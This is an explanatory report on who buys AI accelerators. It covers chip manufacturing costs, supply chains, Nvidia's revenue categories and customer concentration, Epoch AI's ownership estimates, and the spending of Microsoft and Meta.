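# Who buys AI accelerators, and how custom chips may change the buyers

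## What AI accelerators are and how they reach their users

An AI accelerator is a chip that quickly does the arithmetic AI requires. Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centers to train and run the models behind chatbots, coding tools, search and advertising. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the largest seller is the American company Nvidia. Several big technology companies also design their own accelerators. Few people who use an AI model own any of the hardware it runs on, and often the company that built the model doesn't own it either.

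### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of billions of stored numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model's hardware multiplies the input by the weights and sums the results, layer after layer. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 200 billion operations per token. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

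Training sets the values of the weights. The hardware does the same calculation on a piece of example text and compares its prediction with the token that came next. It then works backward through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes around three times as much per token as inference. A developer may repeat this process over trillions of tokens. The chips in a training run also have to keep exchanging results, so they need a very fast network between them. Inference is easier to split into separate jobs, each running on one chip or a small group.

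Most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so they can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this because it has only a modest number of fast cores. A GPU has tens of thousands of simpler cores working in parallel, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Memory matters almost as much as the cores, because the weights have to move from memory to the cores, and a core without data sits idle.

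### GPUs and custom accelerators

Nvidia introduced the GPU in 1999 to render video game graphics. In 2006 it released CUDA, a programming platform that let other software use the same parallel hardware, and AI researchers became its most important users. The GPU is still a general-purpose product. Nvidia counts about 6,000 applications that run on its chips, including climate forecasting and molecular simulation, and over 7.5 million developers who use its tools.

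A custom accelerator handles a much narrower range of work than a GPU. Its designers know roughly which models it will run, so they can leave out circuits those models don't need and use the space and electricity for the multiplications they do need. The two largest examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. The company behind a custom chip also has to supply much of the software, which a GPU buyer gets from Nvidia. If models change in a way the designers didn't expect, such a specialized chip may suit them badly.

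GPUs and custom accelerators are less distinct technically than their names suggest. Nvidia's data center GPUs have had "tensor cores", circuits specifically for AI arithmetic, since 2017. The two differ more clearly commercially, because Nvidia designs each chip for many customers, while a custom accelerator is designed around one company's workloads, even if that company later rents it to others.

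### One chip's route to a user

The B200, for example, is a GPU from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia launched in 2024. Nvidia designs it but has no chip factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a manufacturer of other companies' designs), makes the silicon. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the manufacturing cost into parts, which are a decent guide to who gets paid.

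Each B200 contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 square millimeters each. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that a 12-inch wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies on it work. A wafer holds roughly 65 dies of this size, so about 39 work, at some $440 each, or close to $900 for the pair. The memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, costs far more, at about $2,900 for 192 gigabytes, or around $15 per gigabyte. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory into a single package for about $1,100. Nobody can recover the parts inside a package that fails, so Epoch AI adds about $1,000 per good chip for those losses, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Power parts, a circuit board and final testing account for most of the remaining $500 or so.

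Nvidia pays these bills and also pays contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test its products. It commits some of the money long before a chip exists, because it sometimes places orders it can't cancel or pays deposits to reserve capacity.

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, said a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip, Tom's Hardware reported. At those prices, Epoch AI calculates a gross margin of around 80% on the chip. That probably overstates what Nvidia earns, because the $6,400 production cost excludes research and development, and Nvidia mostly sells GPUs inside larger systems whose other parts likely carry lower margins. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

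This margin is the main reason a large buyer might design its own chip. The buyer takes on a fixed design cost, which can be very large (Huang put Nvidia's spending on its recent GPU designs at over $10 billion), but avoids paying Nvidia's margin on every chip it makes. Designing a chip therefore makes more financial sense the more chips the buyer needs.

Once Nvidia has a finished product, the usual sequence of payments runs like this:

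| Who pays | Who receives the money | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Nvidia | GPUs and the parts that connect them |
| Owner of the computing equipment | Server maker | Finished servers, often with installation |
| Cloud customer, such as a model developer | Owner of the equipment | Use of the servers, for hours or for years |
| End user | Cloud customer | A subscription, or a charge per token |

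The chip changes owner only twice here, when the server maker buys it and when the server maker resells it. After that, customers pay only to use it. The owner of the servers may also rent the building from a landlord, who never owns the chips.

Real chains are often shorter. Some cloud companies and model developers buy directly from Nvidia and arrange the assembly themselves. Google's TPU chain is shorter still. Google helps design the chip, gets it through the chip company Broadcom, installs it in its own data centers and runs its own models on some of the chips. Google Search users pay nothing, since advertisers cover the cost.

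### Paying, owning and using

"Who buys Nvidia's chips?" can therefore mean who pays Nvidia, who owns the chips afterward, or who runs models on them. The answers differ often enough to cause confusion.

Nvidia's accounts mainly record who pays it. Nvidia calls the companies that buy from it "direct customers", including server makers and distributors, and those that buy its products through them "indirect customers". Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where several of the big server makers are based, brought in $42.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. But Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

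Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the most useful public source on ownership, a dataset that credits rented computing capacity to the cloud company that rents it out. The dataset therefore shows OpenAI and Anthropic, which get almost all of their capacity from cloud companies, as owning very little. Epoch AI also uses the word "own" loosely. Outside investors may hold part of a data center through a joint venture, and chips that a technology company owns outright may be collateral for its debts.

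Usage is the hardest of the three to see. Google, for example, divides its chips among its AI laboratory, other products and cloud customers, but doesn't publish the split.

In a contract from November 2025, a different company fills each role. IREN, a specialised AI cloud, agreed to give Microsoft access to Nvidia GB300 systems at its site in Childress, Texas, for five years (IREN, 2025). IREN ordered the GPUs and related equipment from the server maker Dell for about $5.8 billion. Dell pays Nvidia for the GPUs, a step the announcement leaves implicit, while IREN owns them and Microsoft uses them. Microsoft said the capacity was for its own customers, which would add another set of companies at the end of the chain.

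Microsoft's contract with IREN is worth about $9.7 billion. After paying Dell for the equipment, IREN has $3.9 billion left to cover buildings, electricity, staff and borrowing costs before it makes a profit. Microsoft also agreed to prepay 20%, or about $1.9 billion. This is a third of the equipment bill, so Microsoft is helping to finance chips that IREN will keep. IREN gets whatever the GPUs are still worth after five years and bears the risk that they are worth very little.

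Owning the chips hasn't given IREN full control over them. The company delivered Horizon 1, the first of four data centers for the contract, in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Microsoft then asked for changes to the network design. IREN pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized contract revenue back from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly as late as the end of February, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). IREN's co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said Microsoft wanted the changes so it could serve the newest frontier models, and that the extra cost was trivial.

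### The groups of buyers

The hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data center operations: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. They own most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, they rent it to others, use it in their own AI laboratories, and run products such as search and ad recommendation on it, but it is unclear which use is largest.

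Specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds, are younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators. CoreWeave is the biggest, with about 850 megawatts of active data center capacity around the end of 2025. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are dozens more. Neoclouds' customers include hyperscalers, as the IREN contract shows.

Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train large models and sell access to them. Most rent the accelerators they use. Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the capacity it used.

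Enterprises are ordinary businesses that want AI for their own work. Some buy servers because they want more control or need to keep data private. Others rent capacity from a cloud provider, or pay to use a finished model and never deal with the hardware.

Governments buy some accelerators outright, for instance for supercomputers at US national laboratories, but more often they support projects that companies own. Nvidia calls projects that serve a government's national interests "sovereign AI". Epoch AI estimates that they made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies own most of them.

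These groups overlap, and sellers classify them differently. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress listed hyperscalers, AI labs, "AI natives" (roughly, young companies built around AI), enterprises and sovereign customers. Nvidia's accounts divide data center sales into just two categories. Hyperscale covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, while ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) covers specialised data centers across industries and countries. GPUs that IREN buys to serve Microsoft would presumably count as ACIE. If so, some of the demand that appears to come from smaller buyers actually comes from hyperscalers through a middleman.

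### Four ways to count chips

Revenue figures are the easiest to find because companies have to publish their accounts, but data center revenue includes more than chips. Of the $193.7 billion in data center sales that Nvidia reported for the year to January 2026, $31.4 billion was for networking equipment. Revenue figures also understate how much computing power custom accelerators provide, since a company that avoids Nvidia's margin can get the same computing power for less money.

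Counting chips avoids the problem of price, but chips differ widely in speed. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, so a company with a million TPUv7s has far more computing capacity than one with a million H100s.

The H100-equivalent corrects for this. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips:

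$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit speed of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit speed of an H100}}$$

One million TPUv7s therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed instead. Both figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips rarely reach in real work. The formula leaves out memory, for example, although the B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100, and a chip with too little memory bandwidth spends much of its time waiting for data. When comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, Epoch AI cautions that rated speed may not match real-world performance.

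Gigawatts are the natural unit for data centers because power often limits their construction, but power figures can refer to different things. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. Announcements may also quote the capacity of an entire site. IREN calls Childress a 750-megawatt campus, but the four data centers for Microsoft support 200 megawatts of computing equipment.

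A GPU may appear in these ownership figures well before it is used. Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on chip sellers' revenue, and sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Building the servers takes time, and installing them in a data center can take weeks or months more.

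## How concentrated the purchases are

A few companies buy most of the world's AI accelerators. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia's Hyperscale category accounted for 56% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which is the best public figure covering accelerators of all makes, including custom ones. Both percentages depend on which companies count as hyperscalers, and in August 2026 Nvidia changed how it classifies one very large customer.

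### Nvidia's sales by category

Nvidia announced data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the October 2026 quarter, or 93% of its total revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, splits this into $60.1 billion for Hyperscale and $47.5 billion for ACIE. It also reports that ACIE revenue grew 195% over the year, which is consistent with the $16.1 billion for the year-earlier quarter in a table that Nvidia published in August. The figures for earlier quarters below come from that table.

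| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | Hyperscale | ACIE | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| July 2024 | $26.3 billion | $13.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 51% |
| October 2024 | $30.8 billion | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 51% |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | $19.9 billion | $15.6 billion | 56% |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 57% |
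| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

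Hyperscale customers accounted for nearly all of Nvidia's data center growth in the year to October 2025, while ACIE sales barely changed. Between the January and April quarters of 2026, ACIE sales grew by $12.1 billion and Hyperscale sales by $0.8 billion. Hyperscale's share fell because other customers' purchases grew faster, but its dollar sales never dropped. In the latest quarter, Hyperscale sales again grew faster, by 23% compared with 18% for ACIE.

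Nvidia has slightly overstated the smaller buyers' share. In August, its finance chief said that about half of the data center business came from customers beyond the hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*, Fortune), but ACIE's share that quarter was 45%.

Nvidia introduced the two categories in May 2026. Before that, it reported data centers as a single market, alongside gaming, professional visualization, cars and a small remainder. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia has reported both ways and found that the older categories outside the data center add up to a new one called Edge Computing. The change therefore split data center revenue in two without altering the total.

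In its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia said it made the change because its businesses had evolved rapidly and the new framework "better reflects our current and future growth drivers". Investors have reason to want this split because sales outside Hyperscale are probably safer from competition with custom chips. A hyperscaler can design its own chip and buy fewer GPUs, but few enterprises or neoclouds can afford to do so. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

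ACIE combines buyers with little in common. It includes manufacturers that buy a few servers for their own factories, government-backed computing projects and, presumably, IREN, which rents GPUs to Microsoft. If Microsoft cut its spending, IREN's orders might disappear, but the manufacturers' orders probably wouldn't. To judge whether ACIE's growth means Nvidia depends less on the biggest technology companies, an investor needs to know how much of the category comes from neoclouds that rent GPUs to hyperscalers, and Nvidia doesn't publish that figure.

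### Direct customers

Nvidia's filings also list each direct customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue, without naming it. Four customers reached that level in the quarter that ended in October 2025, with 22%, 15%, 13% and 11% of revenue, or 61% in total. Three did in the April 2026 quarter, with 21%, 17% and 16%, compared with two a year earlier, with 16% and 14%. In the first half of fiscal 2027, which ended in July 2026, the three largest accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%.

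The half-year figures imply that direct purchases became much less concentrated between the April and July quarters. The three customers that made up 54% of revenue in the April quarter made up at most 44% for the half year, so their combined share of the July quarter was at most about 36%.

Direct customers include server makers, so these numbers are not necessarily the shares of the companies that use the chips, such as Microsoft and Meta. When Dell buys GPUs for IREN's data centers, for example, the sale counts toward Dell's share. A server maker with hundreds of clients may therefore look like one very large buyer, and a hyperscaler that buys through several server makers may not appear on the list.

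Nvidia's three large direct customers must all have their headquarters in the United States, based on its breakdown of revenue by customer headquarters. The smallest of the three paid about $13 billion in the April 2026 quarter, while all Taiwanese customers together paid $12.0 billion, and customers from China and from the rest of the world each paid less than that. The three could be American server makers (Epoch AI mentions Dell and Supermicro as large direct customers), cloud companies or model developers that buy directly.

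The location of a buyer's headquarters is also a poor guide to who ends up owning the chips, since most of Nvidia's data center sales to Taiwanese customers are for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Nvidia estimates what its indirect customers buy from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It reports that some of them individually account for 10% or more of its revenue, but doesn't name them or give their exact shares. It also estimates that "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. That company may not count as a direct or indirect customer for those chips, even though Nvidia's customers bought them to meet its demand.

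### The company that changed categories

Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because of "a change in their business model" and revised the earlier quarters to match, according to a note under the August table. The note doesn't name the company or give its purchases. But Nvidia had also published the table in May, before the move, so the difference between the two versions gives the company's purchases in each quarter.

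| Quarter ended | Hyperscale in May's table | Hyperscale in August's table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.69 billion | $10.93 billion | $0.24 billion |
| July 2024 | $10.62 billion | $13.42 billion | $2.80 billion |
| October 2024 | $13.39 billion | $15.64 billion | $2.25 billion |
| January 2025 | $19.09 billion | $19.95 billion | $0.85 billion |
| April 2025 | $17.60 billion | $22.26 billion | $4.66 billion |
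| July 2025 | $23.88 billion | $24.17 billion | $0.29 billion |
| October 2025 | $30.34 billion | $35.14 billion | $4.80 billion |
| January 2026 | $33.81 billion | $42.21 billion | $8.40 billion |
| April 2026 | $37.87 billion | $43.05 billion | $5.18 billion |

The move raises Hyperscale's share of data center revenue from 50% to 57% in the April 2026 quarter, and from 54% to 68% in the January quarter. One company had accounted for 29% of ACIE sales in the January quarter, a large share for a category that Nvidia presents as diverse.

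The move also changes which group appears to have led growth in that quarter. Nvidia said at the time that customers other than hyperscalers had led its growth as revenue diversified. May's table supports this, with ACIE growing by $7.6 billion from the previous quarter and Hyperscale by $3.5 billion. In August's table, ACIE grew by $4.0 billion and Hyperscale by $7.1 billion. A single buyer had accounted for nearly half of the ACIE growth shown in May.

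Something similar probably confused analysts in August. S&P Global (2026) reported that Hyperscale revenue for the July quarter beat their forecasts by 11.7%, while ACIE fell 4.1% short. Those percentages imply forecasts of about $43.6 billion for Hyperscale and $42.0 billion for ACIE, which analysts presumably made using the May categories. If the company bought about another $5 billion in the July quarter, then under the old categories Hyperscale would have matched its forecast and ACIE would have beaten its forecast by around 8%. The reclassification may therefore explain all of the apparent weakness among smaller customers.

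Gene Munster, a technology investor, identified the company as SpaceX, which acquired xAI and now rents out some of its computing capacity. That rental business would explain the change in business model. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a repost of Nvidia's November results, also describes the buildout at "SpaceXSI", apparently SpaceX's AI business, in the same item as new cloud services from Oracle and Google.

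The subtraction implies that the company bought 9% of Nvidia's data center sales in fiscal 2026, and as much as 13% in a single quarter. Very few companies buy that much. CoreWeave is one candidate, but it has always rented out GPUs, and the timing of its purchases doesn't match. It added 120 megawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2025, which is roughly 55,000 Blackwell GPUs using Epoch AI's power figures. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, they would have cost around $2 billion. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave was then buying GPUs about ten weeks before switching them on, so most of this spending should fall in Nvidia's July 2025 quarter, when the unidentified company spent only $0.29 billion.

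Such lumpy spending fits xAI better, since it built two giant data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, instead of adding capacity at many sites. The totals don't match as well. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The company had spent $15.9 billion by October 2025, or about $29,000 per H100-equivalent if all that hardware was running at Colossus by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that recent Blackwell racks, with networking, cost less than $50,000 per GPU. Each of these GPUs counts as about 2.5 H100s, so this hardware costs less than $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The older GPUs that xAI bought first provided less computing power per dollar, and Epoch AI warns that its xAI estimates are usually too low because they count chips only after a data center starts operating. These two effects could explain the difference. It's also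 possible that some of the money came from elsewhere, most likely SpaceX, but the identification remains an inference.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Nvidia's categories don't show how much any named company owns, and they leave out every chip Nvidia didn't sell. Epoch AI tries to fill both gaps. It estimates how many accelerators each chip designer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then estimates how many of those chips each owner has.

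Custom chips are easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outsiders in that period. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips take far more work to assign, because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and has many customers.

For the hyperscalers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements on earnings calls. Nvidia attributed about 45% of data center revenue to cloud providers in the July 2024 quarter, and about 50% to *large* cloud providers in several later quarters. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta doesn't run a big public cloud, so adding it should make the total higher. For the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia instead said that its top five "cloud providers and hyperscalers" accounted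 for slightly over 50%. Epoch AI assumes all these percentages include purchases through server makers, since direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

These statements limit the total but don't show how much each company bought, so Epoch AI uses outside analysts' estimates. In late 2024 the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia GPUs each hyperscaler had bought that year. Bloomberg's analysts separately estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025: 19% for Microsoft, 9.3% for Meta, 7.5% for Amazon and 5.6% for Google. Epoch AI uses only the ratios between Omdia's numbers, because Omdia's total for Nvidia was well below Epoch AI's own. Meta's public plans also suggest that Omdia's numbers may be too low. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100's) that year, while Omdia counted 224,000, though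 Meta never confirmed that it had carried out the plan.

Epoch AI then averages and rounds the analysts' estimates of each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's total revenue. It divides these by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue, since data centers made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time and hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards. Microsoft's share rises from 19% to about 21%.

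| Company | Omdia's estimate of Nvidia GPUs bought in 2024 | Epoch AI's share of Nvidia data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's share, most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI had hardly any new analyst estimates for the 2025 column, so it checked the old shares against capital expenditure. If Meta had still been buying 11% of Nvidia's data center products in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital expenditure would have fallen. This seems wrong for a company whose spending was rising quickly because of AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. Microsoft's old share passed the same check. Amazon and Google are harder to check this way because both also spend heavily on custom chips, and Amazon builds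 warehouses too. Finally, Epoch AI scaled down all five companies' shares for the January 2026 quarter to total 53%, to match what Nvidia had said.

The individual shares could easily be off by a few percentage points. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, it got about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

Hyperscalers also get slightly more chips per dollar than other buyers. If they account for a share $h$ of Nvidia's sales and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, the number of chips they get is higher than their revenue share suggests by a factor of

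$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With half of the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the correction factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

Epoch AI uses separate methods for two owners. It estimates xAI's total from the capacity of the company's data centers. For CoreWeave, it uses the GPU and megawatt figures that the company reports, which give about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including GPUs waiting for power. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's running GPUs should have earned $4.9 billion in rental revenue in 2025, compared with the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

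Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the medians, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even if their order is fairly certain. Both companies' totals depend on Nvidia's overall GPU sales, so an error in that figure moves them in the same direction.

Nvidia's new categories, published in May 2026, allow a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates, because Epoch AI wrote its method a month earlier. Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers made up over 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous year. Nvidia's Hyperscale category was very close, at 55% for fiscal 2026. The match is worse for fiscal 2025, when Hyperscale was 47%, while Epoch AI's shares for 2024 add up to 53%. Epoch AI may have attributed too many of the older chips to the five companies,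 unless Nvidia leaves some of their purchases out of Hyperscale.

### Share of sales and share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of the computing capacity from Nvidia chips, and that their share of all AI computing capacity rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter gives slightly lower figures from the same project, about 60% at the start and two-thirds at the end, so the level is less certain than the increase.

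Custom chips account for most of the difference between 60% and 71%. Google was the largest owner at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs provided almost 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents. Without those TPUs, the five companies would own around 64% of the remaining stock.

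Hyperscalers' share of computing power grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Hyperscale's share of Nvidia's sales also rose over most of that period. The large fall in Hyperscale's share came afterward, in the April 2026 quarter, so the difference in dates explains much of the apparent conflict between the two trends. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's published share still ended with 2025, so there is no public estimate of hyperscalers' share of computing power after that.

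Both trends could have continued together, though. Nvidia's quarterly sales are a flow of new chips, while Epoch AI's figure is a stock of everything bought since 2022. The hyperscalers' share of the stock rises whenever their share of new capacity is higher than the share they already have. Suppose, for simplicity, that all new capacity comes either from Nvidia or from custom chips that the hyperscalers keep. If Nvidia supplies a fraction $n$ of new capacity and hyperscalers buy a fraction $s$ of Nvidia's output, then

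$$\text{hyperscalers' share of new capacity} = 1 - n(1 - s)$$

If $s$ is 56%, as in the October 2026 quarter, and Nvidia supplies half of new capacity, hyperscalers would get 78% of that capacity, and their share of the stock would rise from 71%. If Nvidia supplied 80%, they would get 65%, and their share would fall. Their share would stay at 71% if Nvidia supplied about two-thirds.

It's hard to tell whether 2026 was above or below the break-even point. Companies other than the five hyperscalers owned about 40% of Nvidia's computing capacity at the end of 2025 but only 29% of the world's total, so Nvidia can't have supplied much more than 73% of the stock. Its share was probably lower, since some of that 29% is Huawei's chips. This puts Nvidia close to the break-even point. A falling share is more likely than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, Nvidia's Hyperscale category now includes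 a company that probably isn't one of Epoch AI's five, and if $s$ is 50%, the break-even point drops to 58%. Second, hyperscalers no longer keep every custom chip. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, if forecasts of total production held up.

The hyperscalers' share could have changed a lot within a year because the stock of AI computing capacity grows so quickly. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's capacity has grown by about 3.3 times per year since 2022. At that rate, around two-thirds of the capacity in early December 2026 was added after the date of Epoch AI's 71% estimate. If the hyperscalers got only 60% of this newer capacity, their overall share would have fallen to about 64%, roughly where it was in early 2024.

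## Microsoft and Meta: large buyers that rely mainly on Nvidia

Microsoft is probably Nvidia's largest customer, and Meta its second largest. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about 21% and 13% of Nvidia's data center revenue for most of 2025. Both companies also design their own accelerators, but Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its ownership data and notes that they are far less numerous than Google's or Amazon's. This may change for Microsoft in 2027, when it plans to install potentially more than a million of its own chips.

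### Spending on Nvidia's chips

Neither company publishes what it pays Nvidia. The table below estimates these payments by multiplying Epoch AI's shares by Nvidia's data center revenue for the year to January 2026, using the lower shares that Epoch AI assumes for the last quarter. It then compares the estimates with Epoch AI's figures for capital expenditure in calendar 2025. Google is also included.

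| Company | Share of Nvidia data center revenue, most of 2025 | Implied purchases | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Purchases as a share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $39 billion | about $110 billion | 36% |
| Meta | about 13% | $24 billion | $72 billion | 34% |
| Google | about 9% | $17 billion | about $90 billion | 19% |

Epoch AI got lower shares when it worked from capital expenditure, which would put the two companies' purchases at about $35 billion and $21 billion. Either way, around a third of each company's capital expenditure went to Nvidia, compared with less than a fifth of Google's.

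Both companies are spending much more in 2026. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the quarter ended September 30, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected more than $50 billion in the next quarter and about $170 billion for the calendar year (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). In July, Microsoft had forecast more than $175 billion for the year. Hood said the September quarter's figure reflected delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver. IREN's data centers in Childress may be among the delayed sites.

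Microsoft also now spends a larger share on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). They made up about three quarters of its spending in the September quarter, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese business news report. That is about $34 billion. A year earlier, they made up roughly half of $34.9 billion, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported. Spending on short-lived assets therefore roughly doubled, while total spending rose by 30%. Some of the increase paid for more expensive memory and storage, so the number of chips probably grew more slowly.

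Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, about twice what it spent in 2025. Its free cash flow, the cash left after expenses and investment, turned negative in the third quarter.

It's unclear whether Microsoft still accounts for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. That revenue roughly doubled in the three quarters to October 2026 compared with the same quarters a year earlier, while Microsoft's capital expenditure is on track to grow by around 55% in 2026. If a third of that spending still goes to Nvidia, Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue must have fallen well below 21%. But the shift in spending toward short-lived assets suggests that Nvidia may be getting more than a third. Meta's spending has grown about as fast as Nvidia's sales, so there is less reason to expect a large change in its share.

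Nvidia's chips provided at most about 73% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025. If Microsoft owned 21% of that Nvidia capacity and Meta 12% or 13%, Microsoft had no more than about 3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware and Meta no more than about 2 million. These rough estimates exclude AMD's GPUs and the companies' own chips.

### What the chips do

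Microsoft uses its accelerators for its Azure cloud customers, its own products and research. Azure's revenue was $33.17 billion in the September quarter, up 48% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Much of that revenue comes from ordinary computing and storage. Microsoft had $677 billion in commercial contracts it had yet to deliver on, 73% more than a year earlier. Some are with model developers, including OpenAI.

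Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is the largest of the company's own AI products and had 30 million paid seats by mid-2026. It uses the same chips that Microsoft rents to cloud customers. Hood said in October that demand still exceeded supply, so each GPU that serves Copilot leaves Microsoft with one fewer to rent out.

Better software can relieve some of this pressure. In January 2026, Microsoft said it had raised the throughput of the OpenAI models behind its Copilots by 50%. For that workload, this is as useful as having 50% more chips.

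Meta has used most of its accelerators for its own services. They run the ranking models that select which posts and advertisements each user sees on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta also uses them to train large language models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it mostly recovers the cost of its chips indirectly, when better ranking keeps people on its apps or makes them more likely to click on an ad. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, to $64.6 billion, while its capital expenditure nearly doubled, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

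Meta may also start renting out computing capacity. Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity, though the plans could still change (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). Eight days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). No outside customer seems to have rented capacity from Meta so far.

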